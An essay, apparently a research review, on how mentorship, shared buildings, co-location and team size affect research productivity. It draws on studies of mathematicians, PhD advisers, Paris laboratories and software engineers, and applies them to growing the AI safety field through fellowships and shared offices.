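The gains from mentoring compound only if good mentors produce people who become mentors themselves. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom, lets researchers trace this over generations. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) used it to count how many students each of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 had trained. They compared the counts with simulated family trees that kept everyone's graduation date and number of students but shuffled who had taught whom.

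Mentors who trained fewer than three students produced people who later trained 37 per cent more students than expected, which would be surprising if mentors simply passed on their habits. Among mentors who trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29 per cent more people than expected, and students from the last third trained 31 per cent fewer.

Malmgren and his colleagues offer two kinds of explanation for each result. Mentors with few students may give each one more attention, or they may attract students with a greater aptitude for mentoring. Mentors with many students may give each one less attention as the mentors get older, or ambitious students may prefer younger mentors. The first explanation in each pair is about teaching and the second is about selection. Shuffling the family tree of mentors and students shows that the pattern is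 not due to chance, but it can't separate teaching from selection, because students and mentors chose each other.

Another of their results is more useful for judging compounding. Mathematicians who had the chance to mentor throughout their careers trained about ten students each, and this average hardly changed in sixty years. But the share who got that chance changed sharply with the world wars, the start of the Cold War and increases in research funding. This suggests that the supply of new mathematicians grew mainly because there were more posts and money, not because each mentor trained more students. The number of posts could easily matter more than the small difference in growth rates in the earlier example of mentor growth.

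Economists have gone further in separating teaching from selection. Angrist and Diederichs (2025), in *Dissertation Paths*, linked about 8,000 doctoral graduates of eight elite American universities to their advisers and to the papers the graduates published in leading journals in the six years after graduating. Their first results look like strong evidence for mentorship. Students with an adviser among the top 10 per cent of researchers published 0.7 more papers than other students. The record of the adviser's earlier students was an even better predictor. For each additional paper those students had published on average, a new student published 0.43 more, an increase of about 25 per cent.

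But promising students look for advisers with a good record, so Angrist and Diederichs repeated the analysis for whole universities. Suppose the best students at Princeton all choose the same famous adviser, who teaches them nothing special. Those students will do better than their classmates, but Princeton's average will be no higher than it would be without the adviser. If the adviser does help, Princeton's average should be higher while the adviser is there.

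Most of the apparent benefit shrank or became too uncertain to rely on. The success of an adviser's past students no longer clearly predicted anything. When advisers whose students had done exceptionally well moved to another university, there was little sign that graduates of the new university started to publish more. Only the advisers' own research still predicted how much graduates published. If a university's advisers each published one more paper in the preceding five years, its graduates published about 0.16 more papers. Even this may partly reflect selection, since a department that hires productive professors could attract better applicants.

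Like Waldinger, Angrist and Diederichs find that juniors seem to gain from strong senior researchers and don't seem to lose much from sharing them. Each additional student in a year group added 1.4 to 1.6 papers to the total, whether the group was large or small. Angrist and Diederichs conclude that the universities had plenty of spare advising capacity, although the busiest 10 per cent of advisers already accounted for about half of all advising relationships. The constant gain per student is also evidence against juniors learning a great deal from one another, because graduates of large year groups should then have done better than graduates of small ones.

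A shared subject seems to help, though the evidence is weaker. Economists who cited an adviser's work in their dissertation later published about 15 per cent more, but the estimate was too imprecise to interpret at the level of whole universities. Angrist and Diederichs also cite Liénard and colleagues, who found in 2018 that life scientists were more successful when their doctoral research drew on the field of an adviser or mentor. Both findings could instead arise because able students are better at choosing an adviser who suits them.

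Way and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a 2019 study of computer science professors. They attributed how much researchers published more to where they currently worked than to where they had trained. This would weaken the case for gathering researchers to help juniors, but the study leaves out people who never became professors, and much of the effect of training in Waldinger's data appeared among them. Good training may also help people get a job at a good university, in which case comparing people with similar jobs removes part of the effect of their training. Professors and departments also choose each other, so the study can't fully separate the effect of a workplace from its choice of staff. Yan and Ni's much larger study of American academics found that moving to another university made little difference.

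Waldinger's is the only one of these studies with a change in mentors that neither students nor mentors chose. Waldinger found that senior researchers matter a great deal to beginners. Angrist and Diederichs give reason to expect a smaller effect where students can already choose among several good advisers, as in elite American departments.

### AI safety fellowships

Many people now enter AI safety through a fellowship rather than a doctorate. MATS, one of the best known, pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher who supervises a project for a few months, while the fellow works alongside others in the same intake. In Anthropic's Fellows Program, the company's own researchers mentor people from outside it. Kidd (2023), who was helping to run MATS at the time, explained the reasoning behind such programmes in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*. Mentors know many things they have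 never written down, and a fellow who can ask them avoids predictable mistakes. The other fellows bring different ideas and criticise each other's plans. Kidd wanted fellows to absorb a mentor's way of thinking without deferring to it, and he pointed to several who had published criticisms of their mentors' research.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of what people in the field had written about hiring, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, though getting into at least one is easier than that figure suggests because people can apply to several. Some programmes nevertheless leave places empty.

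According to the survey, MATS reports that 80 per cent of its participants before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10 per cent founded an organisation in the field. A separate tally of several programmes also came to around 80 per cent, though its compiler warned that it might not be reliable. The survey's author suspects the true figure across all fellowships is lower, especially for short or remote ones.

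Even if the 80 per cent figure for later employment is exactly right, it is weak evidence of what mentors contributed, because a programme that takes three applicants in a hundred chooses people who were likely to find work in the field anyway. MATS's 2024 report does suggest that the programme substantially changed what its alumni went on to do, but the employment figure alone cannot establish this. The figure also does not distinguish a year of routine work from an important discovery.

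Comparing fellows with rejected applicants could provide a better test. According to the survey, reviewers have very little time for each application, and promising people miss out for fairly random reasons. If luck decides who narrowly gets in and who narrowly misses out, the two groups should be about equally able, and a later difference between them would mostly come from the fellowship. Some of the rejected applicants would have joined other programmes by then, so the comparison would measure how much more this fellowship helps than the next best option.

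Testing for compounding would also require finding out how many former fellows later become mentors. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) suggests a way to do this for academics. It counts how many people each researcher has trained within 25 years of graduating, and treats anyone who has trained nobody as a dropout, even if they still publish. Twenty-five years is too long to wait in AI safety, but a programme could ask its alumni after three years how many people they have mentored.

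The results from German mathematics probably overstate what a fellowship can do, because a doctoral student spent years in the department and a fellow spends only months with a mentor. But mathematics was already a mature subject, with textbooks and agreed standards of proof. Kidd thinks alignment research has little of either, which would make an experienced person's judgement harder to replace.

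### Where should scarce mentors work?

Kidd thought the field was most short of research leads, people who can choose a problem, explain why solving it would reduce the danger, and direct others. Programmes that teach engineering skills can grow quickly because they need only machine learning tutors, who are plentiful. Research leads take longer to train, but they create jobs for others. When one joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had stopped hiring long before, the institute immediately hired five people.

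Kidd wanted junior researchers to learn together, but he thought alignment organisations should stay small, because one that outgrows its supply of research managers loses focus. He also wanted several teams working on approaches that would not all fail for the same reason. A fellowship makes this combination possible, since the fellows can share an office while their mentors work for a dozen different employers.

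*There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023) made a stronger case against leaving the training to existing employers. Hobbhahn had just founded one of the new organisations, Apollo Research, and admitted that this made him biased. His main complaint was that the field turned away far too many capable people. He guessed that there were between two and twenty times as many capable people as jobs. The low figure counted people who could contribute within a month, and the high one counted people who would need up to half a year of decent mentorship.

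Hobbhahn agreed that mentors were scarce, which could leave new organisations with nobody to teach beginners, but he thought the existing arrangement wasted the mentors there were. Many worked for large AI companies, where they had computing power, excellent colleagues and high salaries, but little reason to take on many beginners. The companies were not growing their safety teams quickly enough to hire the beginners to work with them. Since every senior researcher was once junior, he thought the field could get more mentors by letting people try mentoring. He thought many fairly junior researchers would already be good at it, some because they had managed people elsewhere, and that a new organisation would give them somewhere to learn.

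He conceded that it is normally wiser to join an established organisation, find a mentor there and help it grow. He favoured starting new ones only because he thought the established ones were growing too slowly. One reader had assumed that expanding them would be more efficient, since they already had managers and offices, but gave up the idea after people who worked there explained how difficult expansion was. Another objected that every independent organisation is one more place from which dangerous information could leak, and preferred semi-separate groups inside the existing ones.

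The academic evidence on Hobbhahn's claim about mentors is mixed. The mathematicians who trained only one or two students produced unusually prolific mentors, so a person doesn't need a long record of supervision to be a good influence. Prolific mentors got worse results with their later students, which suggests that practice doesn't make a large difference, unless the better students had gone elsewhere. However, Waldinger finds that the senior person's research ability matters, as do Angrist and Diederichs. A new organisation full of beginners will usually have weaker senior researchers than Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

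For the juniors Hobbhahn had in mind, though, the alternative was often no mentor at all. Suppose a first-rate mentor raises a junior's output by half, roughly the size of Waldinger's effect, and an inexperienced one raises it by a fifth. If the company's first-rate mentors teach 20 juniors and inexperienced mentors teach another 40 who would otherwise have nobody, the inexperienced mentors add as much output as 8 unmentored juniors would produce, nearly matching the 10 added by the first-rate mentors. The inexperienced mentors would do harm only if they drew juniors away from better mentors or gave up more valuable research of their own to teach.

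Much has changed since 2023, when Hobbhahn assumed that 100 to 500 people worldwide worked full-time on alignment. The fellowships alone expect to train at least 2,000 people in 2026. There are now many more ways to enter the field, and the shortage has moved to more senior levels. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a field with a good supply of young researchers and too few senior ones to guide them. If each mentor took three fellows, this year's intake would need about 670 to 830 mentors, or fewer if some taught more than one group.

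Employers have responded by hiring very selectively. In interviews that the survey draws on, hiring managers said they look for people who can contribute with little supervision, because nobody has time to supervise them. Recent progress in AI is pushing demand in the same direction, and the survey predicts that the need for junior staff will fall. This makes Hobbhahn's point about learning by doing more urgent, since a field that hires only people who need no mentor will train few more of them. It also weakens his hope that more organisations would solve the problem, because another employer that wants only independent researchers adds to the competition for senior people and does little for beginners.

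Hobbhahn suggested measuring progress by whether at least half of MATS fellows find a job straight after the programme. The 80 per cent that MATS reports doesn't show whether this happens, because it includes people who started work in the field much later.

Organisations could ease the shortage by hiring research managers, who help researchers plan and finish projects but do not need to be outstanding researchers themselves. Research managers are among the hardest people to find, according to the survey. If they can take over part of a mentor's work, the strongest researchers could guide more juniors in the same time. Large companies can also let their own researchers mentor people outside the company. An Anthropic researcher who supervises an outside fellow avoids the problem Hobbhahn described, and the fellow remains free to work elsewhere afterwards.

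## Does good feedback require the same employer, or only the same building?

If feedback generally worked as it does when an Anthropic researcher mentors an outside fellow, researchers could share a building and still work for whichever organisations the field needed them in. A Paris university that had to move its laboratories to remove asbestos provides some useful evidence on the effect of sharing a building.

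### Laboratories that had to move

In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) used laboratory moves at the Jussieu campus in Paris as a natural experiment. The campus contained a lot of asbestos, which the French government banned from public buildings in 1996. From 1997 a separate public body emptied and cleaned the campus section by section. Laboratories had to move, often at short notice and with little say over where they went, so many got neighbours they had not chosen. Catalini tracked which pairs of laboratories wrote papers together, using 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. Over that period the moves brought 383 pairs into the same building and separated 248.

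Sharing a building made two laboratories 3.5 times more likely to collaborate. Collaboration was rare, though. Only 0.4 per cent of pairs wrote anything together in a given year, and a shared building added about 1.5 percentage points. New neighbours did not start to collaborate more until at least two years after a move.

Catalini tested whether being nearby helps scientists collaborate mainly by making joint work easier, with fewer journeys and simpler meetings, or by helping them discover each other. Laboratories that lose a shared building should collaborate less under the first explanation, but carry on under the second because they have already met. He found no significant fall after separation and concluded that discovery matters more in deciding who works with whom. The evidence is imprecise, though. Depending on the statistical model, he estimated that separation either raised the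 number of joint papers by more than moving into the same building did or reduced it by about a third, and he could not distinguish either estimate from no change.

Distance does seem to have hurt the quality of joint work. New neighbours who collaborated were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the most cited quarter, while pairs that no longer shared a building produced fewer such papers. So old partners may keep working together at a distance but produce less of their best work.

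The extra collaboration came mostly from pairs of laboratories whose earlier papers shared few keywords or references. Pairs already working on similar subjects showed no measurable gain, presumably because they knew of each other from journals and conferences. AI safety groups look more like these similar pairs, since they read the same papers and recruit from the same fellowships. The moves also didn't make laboratories more collaborative overall, because the joint work they gained with new neighbours did not make up for what they lost with laboratories elsewhere on the campus.

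The Paris laboratories had their own leaders and research plans, like the tenants of a shared office. But they belonged to one university campus and had little reason to keep secrets from each other, so the study is better evidence about sharing a building than about sharing an employer.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

Harvard's medical researchers are a closer match for a field with many employers, because the hospitals affiliated with its medical school are separately owned and managed. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) describes a randomised experiment run there as part of a competition for medical imaging grants. Applicants had to attend an evening event. About 400 people came over three nights, and the organisers assigned them at random to rooms of 28 to 43 people, where they spent 90 minutes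 discussing posters of one another's ideas. Everyone later received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, so people who missed a conversation because they were in a different room still got the written information.

Of the pairs who shared a room, 0.28 per cent applied for a grant together, 75 per cent more than the 0.16 per cent of pairs who attended on the same night but in different rooms. Only 19 same-room pairs applied together, about 11 of which would probably have done so anyway, and the margin of error runs from almost no effect to more than a doubling. Reviewers gave the same-room pairs' applications about the same scores as the others, so sharing a room did not visibly improve the proposals.

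Eight of those 19 pairs came from different hospitals. Boudreau and colleagues' figures imply that, among all pairs from different hospitals, about 0.15 per cent of those who shared a room applied together, compared with 0.08 per cent of those who didn't. Both rates are tiny, but there is no sign in them that an introduction is useful only to people with the same employer. Pairs from the same hospital were more likely to apply together anyway, and this difference was about three times the effect of the session. Nobody had assigned people to hospitals at random, so the difference could come from sharing an employer, sharing a building or already knowing each other.

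The session mainly helped pairs in the same clinical area, such as two cancer researchers, which appears to contradict Catalini's finding that in Paris the gain went to laboratories with little in common. Both results make sense if contact mainly helps people who did not already know of each other. Laboratories in the same specialty on one campus usually know of each other, but two cancer researchers among Harvard's 11,000 medical faculty may not. In AI safety, introductions would then help newcomers and people from neighbouring fields most. They would help well-known senior researchers least, although the case for gathering is mostly about those researchers.

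Clancy argues in *What's New Under the Sun*, a newsletter on innovation research, that being physically close matters a great deal for starting a working relationship but much less for continuing one. If he is right, visits could replace part of what a permanent office provides. Catalini and two co-authors found that cheaper travel led scientists to take on more high-quality and novel projects together, and that good scientists in weak local environments gained most, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018).

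### Sitting near teammates

Once people have found each other, someone still has to read their work regularly. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, measured this kind of feedback among software engineers at a large online retailer. Colleagues had to review each engineer's code before it went live, and they left written comments on particular passages, much as they might on a draft paper. The economists' data for the period around the 2020 office closures contain 174,014 comments on the work of 1,055 engineers.

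Before the pandemic, about half of the engineers at headquarters belonged to teams that sat together in one building. Another third belonged to teams split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, sometimes only because a new member could not find a desk near the others. Once the offices closed, everyone worked remotely, so if sitting together had been producing extra feedback, the gap in feedback between the two kinds of team should have shrunk.

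While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received 24 per cent more comments than those on split teams, and most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed. Emanuel and her colleagues estimate that sitting together increased feedback by 18 per cent, or about one and a half comments per program. Comments from people outside the team did not change in this way, so it is unlikely that the engineers who sat together simply had work that needed more review before the pandemic. The lost comments were disproportionately ones that a model trained on engineers' ratings predicted would be useful.

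Everyone in this comparison had the same employer, and managers expected them to review each other's work. A ten-minute walk between their desks still reduced feedback as much as living several states apart did. Having one distant teammate reduced feedback by 14.5 per cent among people who still shared a building, apparently because the whole team moved its daily meeting onto video. A safety researcher at an AI company with teammates split between London and California shares an employer with all of them, but may get less feedback than someone who sits beside a few collaborators from other organisations.

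Engineers with the most to learn gained the most from sitting near their teammates. When the offices closed, engineers new to the company whose teams had sat together lost about two more comments per program than new engineers on split teams. For young engineers, the difference was about two and a half. Women lost more than men, partly because they asked fewer colleagues for comments when they could not ask in person. Sitting near teammates made no detectable difference to the feedback received by engineers who were neither young nor new to the company.

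The extra feedback seems to have improved the work. When the company later called staff back to the office three days a week, engineers whose teams were in one place became 1.4 percentage points less likely than others to introduce a serious bug, which happened in 3.5 per cent of programs. Younger and newer engineers gained about twice as much as the average. Engineers who had spent more time sitting with their team also kept writing better code after everyone had gone remote, which suggests that what they learned lasted.

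Senior engineers gave most of the feedback, and they wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. Before the offices closed, senior engineers on teams that sat together produced less than those on dispersed teams. The gap disappeared when the offices closed and returned when they reopened, so it probably doesn't just reflect who joined which team. In an earlier version of the study, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) found that sitting near colleagues reduced pay rises in the short run but increased them in the long run.

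AI safety has many junior people and few senior ones, so this training could take a lot of senior researchers' time. Putting a strong researcher among beginners is worthwhile only if the beginners' later work is worth more than the research that person gives up to train them. Employers may also provide too little training. At the retailer, engineers who had trained on teams that sat together were more likely to leave for better jobs while the offices were closed, so the company lost part of what it had invested. In an office shared by several organisations, a mentor could spend time on juniors who never work for the mentor's employer. The field would still benefit, but someone has to be willing to fund the mentor's time.

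These engineers wrote software for a retailer, and the feedback data end in December 2020, before coding assistants built on large language models were common. A more important limitation for this question is that the engineers were teammates. The study shows that colleagues give each other less feedback when they work apart, but it can't show how much feedback people give each other when they work close together for different employers.

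### Neighbours who work for other firms

An inventor in a place like Silicon Valley is close to many others in the same field, a large number of whom work for other employers. If such inventors become more productive, people must be able to get much of the benefit of colleagues without sharing an employer.

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 American inventors and appeared to show that those who moved to a city with a large cluster in their field went on to produce more and better patents. Inventors were already very concentrated, with 69 per cent of those in computer science working in the ten largest clusters, and Moretti argued that this made the country as a whole more inventive.

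The result has not held up well. Wiebe re-examined the data and code in a comment also titled *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*. Moretti had tracked how patenting changed around the time an inventor's cluster changed. He had also used an instrumental variable, a technique that tries to isolate changes in cluster size unrelated to the inventors' own success. Wiebe reports in *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026) that the first analysis used the wrong model and the second contained a coding error. When he corrected both, he found no effect. The code that prepared the data also produced a slightly different dataset each time he ran it. The *American Economic Review*, which published the original article, has accepted his comment.

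Inventors in large clusters patent more, but that could be because ambitious inventors move to places like Silicon Valley. With a null result after correction, Moretti's article no longer supports the claim that neighbours at other firms are a great help, though the null result doesn't prove that they are useless.

### Offices that AI safety organisations share

People from different AI safety organisations already share offices. In Berkeley, Constellation and FAR Labs provide desks to people from several organisations. Redwood Research has worked from Constellation, and the research non-profit FAR.AI runs FAR Labs. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a similar space, whose tenants have included Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn founded, and fellows from MATS. All three are far smaller than the Jussieu campus, with its 3,750 professors.

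Small organisations should gain most from sharing an office. In the earlier example, each of the first 20 colleagues adds 0.01 to a researcher's output and later ones add nothing, so someone in a group of five, with four colleagues, produces 1.04 units. If the group moves into an office with at least 16 other researchers who help as much as colleagues would, the same person produces 1.2. A team of 25 gains nothing from the move because its members already have 24 colleagues each. A shared office could therefore remove one of the main disadvantages of the new organisations Hobbhahn wanted, without merging them.

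It is harder to establish whether these offices do this in practice. A list of tenants shows who could have met, and people who enjoy an office will usually say it helps them. Joint papers are better evidence, but organisations that choose the same office may have wanted to work together anyway. Catalini faced the same problem. Before the asbestos removal began, pairs of laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times more likely to collaborate than other pairs, but the university was also trying to keep related fields close together.

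Counting joint papers would also be slow. An office with ten tenant organisations has 45 pairs. If sharing the office raises each pair's chance of collaborating by 1.5 percentage points a year, as sharing a building did in Paris, we should expect about two extra collaborations every three years, too few to distinguish from luck. Acknowledgements would be more informative, because a researcher can comment on many drafts in the time it takes to write one paper. Oettl used them to identify helpful immunologists. An office could count how often its tenants thank people from the building's other organisations, before and after moving in, and compare the change with that in similar groups elsewhere.

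### What only an employer can add

Sharing an office makes it easier to talto good critics from other organisations, but it doesn't give them permission to see the work. Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company is testing whether a monitoring system catches an unreleased model when it disobeys instructions. A colleague at the same company can read the model's outputs, inspect the code and run the test again. A friend from another organisation in the same office may hear only a vague description, and could easily miss an important flaw.

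Colleagues who share tools can also try out a suggestion instead of just making it, and a manager can move someone onto a struggling project for a month. An employer can also make feedback part of the job. At the retailer, two people typically reviewed each change because the company required it. People who only share an office don't have to read each other's drafts, and busy senior researchers often have good reasons not to.

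These advantages depend on the company letting its own staff talk freely. A company that worries about leaks may restrict some results to the people working on them. A safety researcher two floors away would then know little more about the project than an outsider, and be little better able to comment on it.

The same confidentiality cuts the company's researchers off from everyone else. If a company must approve a paper before outsiders can see it, outsiders can comment only after the author has chosen the method and run the experiments. They can still find mistakes, but too late to save the author three months. A company researcher may also know from internal experiments that an outsider's plan will fail, but not be free to say so. Knowledge of failures is among the most useful things a colleague can offer, and much of it is never published, so the outsider may spend months rediscovering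 it.

The simple formula for increasing returns, in which each colleague adds 0.01, gives an idea of how much confidentiality could matter. It gave 199 units for one organisation of 100 and 124 for four isolated organisations of 25. If the four organisations shared a building and people could help neighbours from other organisations with four-fifths of their work, each neighbour would add 0.008. The total would rise to 184, which is four-fifths of the gain from merging. If confidentiality let them discuss only a fifth of their work, the total would be 139, and sharing a building would provide a fifth of that gain.

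That share varies a great deal with the kind of research. Someone who studies the internal computations of a model that anyone can download can discuss all of their work with a neighbour from another organisation, except perhaps an idea they want to publish first. Theoretical work and experiments on public models are similar. People who work on a company's unreleased models or the security of its systems can discuss the least. A theorist or a researcher who uses public models gains little useful access by joining a frontier company, and may lose the freedom to show unfinished work to the best critic in the field if that person works elsewhere. Someone who works on unreleased models or security may have no useful critics outside the company.

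Companies can loosen their limits on what staff share with outsiders. They can approve early drafts of safety papers quickly, allow staff to tell others which approaches have failed, or sign agreements that let particular outsiders see unreleased work. Each measure carries some risk of a leak, but none requires anyone to change jobs. These measures would also help researchers at rival companies, who have the most to learn from each other's confidential results and the least freedom to discuss them.

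A shared office could give a junior researcher at a small non-profit most of what the commenter in Xu's thread had in mind, which was good people to learn from and get feedback from, as long as senior people work there and have time to help. It would do much less for a senior researcher at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, who probably know each other already and may not be allowed to discuss the projects on which they most need each other's criticism.

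## Do larger teams and larger groups do better research?

Most studies of size in science are about the size of teams or the number of people a research leader supervises. Very few are about the size of the employer, which the case for gathering AI safety researchers depends on. Researchers at one employer can still work in teams of any size, and a research leader there may supervise two people or thirty.

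In these studies, a *team* is everyone listed as an author on one paper. A *research group* is everyone who works under one leader, such as a professor with doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers (people with doctorates in temporary research posts). An *organisation* is everyone with the same employer. A frontier AI company's "safety team" is closer to an organisation in this sense, because its staff work on many papers under several leaders.

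Members of a research team can belong to different groups, or even different organisations. Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi (2008), in *Multi-university research teams*, examined 4.2 million papers from three decades and found that collaborations between universities were the fastest-growing kind of authorship. So if large teams do well, that could be a reason to gather researchers under one employer, or just for employers to collaborate more.

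### What extra authors bring

A year earlier, the same three researchers had compared teams with single authors, using 19.9 million papers. In science and engineering, papers with several authors received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955, and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Team papers had also become 6.3 times as likely as single-author papers to receive at least 1,000 citations. A team has more people to cite its own work, but leaving out self-citations cut the advantage by only 5 to 10 per cent in the fields they checked.

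Citations per paper tend to overstate the productivity of teams, because a paper with more authors usually takes more people's time. In the 1990s, papers by two authors received 1.74 times as many citations as papers by one. If each co-author did as much work as a single author, pairs earned fewer citations per person. Nobody recorded how much time each author spent, so this doesn't prove that pairs were less efficient, but the citation advantage isn't evidence of increasing returns. It also doesn't show whether sharing an employer helps, because co-authors at two different universities count as a team just as co-authors at the same one do.

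### Do small teams produce the newer ideas?

Some papers open a new line of work, while others solve a problem that earlier researchers posed, and both kinds can collect thousands of citations. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans tried to distinguish these two kinds of work among more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published a later version in 2019, and it became one of the best-known arguments for small teams.

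They used the disruption index, which compares how later researchers cite a paper with how they cite the older work it drew on. If they cite the paper and ignore its references, it has displaced the older work. If they cite both, it has developed the older work. Let *f* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both the paper and at least one reference, and *r* the number that cite a reference but not the paper. The index is

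D = (*f* − *b*) / (*f* + *b* + *r*)

and runs from −1 for pure development to 1 for pure disruption. Suppose a paper has three references. Five later papers cite it alone, two cite it together with a reference, and three cite only a reference. Then D is (5 − 2) / 10, or 0.3, which makes the paper mildly disruptive.

Wu and colleagues found that papers became less disruptive with each additional team member. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5 per cent most cited, but 72 per cent more likely to write one among the 5 per cent most disruptive. Teams of ten wrote more highly cited papers, mostly by developing ideas that were already popular. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention.

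Part of this effect comes from what the teams study, since a huge experiment needs more people than a review article. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, and controlled for subject matter, nearly two-thirds of the effect remained. The pattern also held in 90 per cent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions included engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and the data covered only journals. Machine learning researchers also publish mainly at conferences, so the result is least secure in the subject closest to AI safety.

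### The dispute over the index

A more general weakness of the index is that one extra reference can sharply lower a paper's score. Suppose the authors in the example had also cited a famous paper. One of the five researchers who cited their paper but none of its original references also cites the famous one, and ten other papers cite the famous one but not theirs. Now *f* is 4, *b* is 3 and *r* is 13, so D falls from 0.3 to 0.05, even though the paper contains the same idea and has the same seven citations.

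Reference lists have grown over the decades. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that this growth lowers the index over time for reasons unrelated to innovation. They also found that team size had a very small effect on the index, which turned positive for teams of eight or more authors.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) found across 47 million papers that larger teams cite more references, which would lower their disruption scores even if their ideas were just as new. After they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors, the recalculated scores rose with team size.

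Huang and Xie also built a new measure that scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. On this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the measure on six collections of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers, by checking how often a breakthrough outscored an ordinary paper. With the new measure, the breakthrough scored higher 94 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the collection. With the original index, it scored higher 26 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The original index's figure for computer science papers that had won awards for lasting influence was 55 per cent.

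Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). Lingfei Wu was also the first author of the original study. Their main example is a 1995 paper that won a share of a Nobel Prize for producing a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of very cold matter, from sodium atoms. Another team had just made one from rubidium, so the sodium paper extended a discovery, which fits its score of −0.55 on the original index. It scores +0.61 on the new measure. Of 107 Nobel papers that the original index classes as developmental, the new measure classes all but one as disruptive.

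This happens because a reference with less than half as many citations as the paper can never produce a negative score. For example, if a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 30, the score for that pair is (70 − 30) / 100, or +0.4, even if everyone who cites the reference also cites the paper. Most reference lists contain many little-cited works, which raise the average.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the breakthrough test. If the paper had 1,000 citations instead of 100, the lowest possible score against that reference would be +0.94. The new measure therefore tends to give heavily cited papers higher scores, and prize-winning papers are heavily cited. Larger teams also get more citations, so some of the new result may just repeat that older finding.

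In their reply, Lin, Yang and Wu compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that teams were still more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work. They did not report whether single authors were still more likely to produce highly disruptive work, which is the part of the original claim that people usually quote. The two sides also disagree about whether the original index falls as reference lists grow. Huang and Xie found a steep fall up to about 30 references, while Lin, Yang and Wu found no consistent trend in a different sample.

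Until this question is settled, team size is a poor guide to whether a team's ideas will be new. Developmental work may also be what a safety problem needs. For example, making a known method of monitoring AI systems reliable enough to use is not disruptive, but it may do more good than inventing the method did.

### Where teammates work and who leads them

Other researchers have studied how teams of a given size organise themselves. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. As the distance between authors grew from nothing to more than 600 kilometres, the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from 28 to 22 per cent. After adjustment for differences such as field, period, team size and the individual authors, the fall was from 20.4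 to 19.5 per cent, a very small difference on a disputed index.

Lin, Frey and Wu's evidence on who does what is more useful, because it doesn't depend on the index. They collected 89,575 statements of authors' contributions, which some journals ask for. When the same scientist switched from a local to a remote team, the chance that they helped conceive the research fell from 63 to 51 per cent, while their chance of performing experiments hardly changed. In local teams, a little-known author and a famous one were about as likely to conceive research together as two authors of equal standing, but in remote teams they were much less likely to. Some of the local pairs were probably students and their advisers, who would plan research together anyway.

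Two people from different organisations in Berkeley would count as a local team here, so the finding is a reason for juniors to work near the people who choose the problems, even if they have different employers.

In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (2022), Fengli Xu, Wu and Evans used the same kind of statements to measure hierarchy. They calculated the share of a paper's authors who led the work, for example by designing or writing it. If two people in a team of eight lead, the share is 0.25. They trained a model on the statements and used it to estimate this share for 16.4 million papers.

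Flatter teams combined topics in more unusual ways and had more influence after twenty years, while hierarchical teams got more citations in the first ten years. Leaders of hierarchical teams published more, and the people supporting them published less. These differences also appeared when the same person moved between teams of the same size, so differences between the people who join each kind of team can't fully explain them. Xu, Wu and Evans still say that the causes are unclear. For example, leaders may share control only on projects that are already uncertain and original.

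Larger teams tend to be more hierarchical, but size doesn't determine what share of a team helps design the study. A manager can raise that share without hiring or dismissing anyone. Kidd thought AI safety was shortest of people who can choose a problem and direct others. A junior researcher who spends three years running other people's experiments gets little practice at either, and this can happen in an organisation of eight people or 500.

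### Groups under one leader

In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) asked British biologists how many people worked for them, then counted the papers each of 398 group leaders had published in five years. The average group had 7.3 members, including the leader, and the largest had 31. Leaders of groups twice as large published about 48 per cent more papers, and their papers received less than 10 per cent more citations each.

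That looks like a loss of efficiency, but Cook and his colleagues found a better explanation. For a group with *x* members besides the leader, the number of papers in five years was roughly

10.1 + 1.9*x*

A leader with five people would publish about 20 papers, or 3.3 per head counting the leader. With ten people the total would be about 29, or 2.6 per head. Each additional member adds 1.9 papers regardless of team size. Output per head falls only because the leader's contribution of about ten papers is averaged over more people.

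This is evidence against both crowding and increasing returns in groups of this size. A curve that allowed each new member to add more, or less, than the last did not fit noticeably better than a straight line. However, a gain as small as the earlier example's 1 per cent per colleague would be hard to detect, because few of the groups had more than a dozen members. Leaders of small or unproductive groups may also have been less willing to reply. The literature review in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, a 2016 study of research centres, similarly reports that groups seem to need about five to eight members to work well, with no conclusive evidence of further gains from size.

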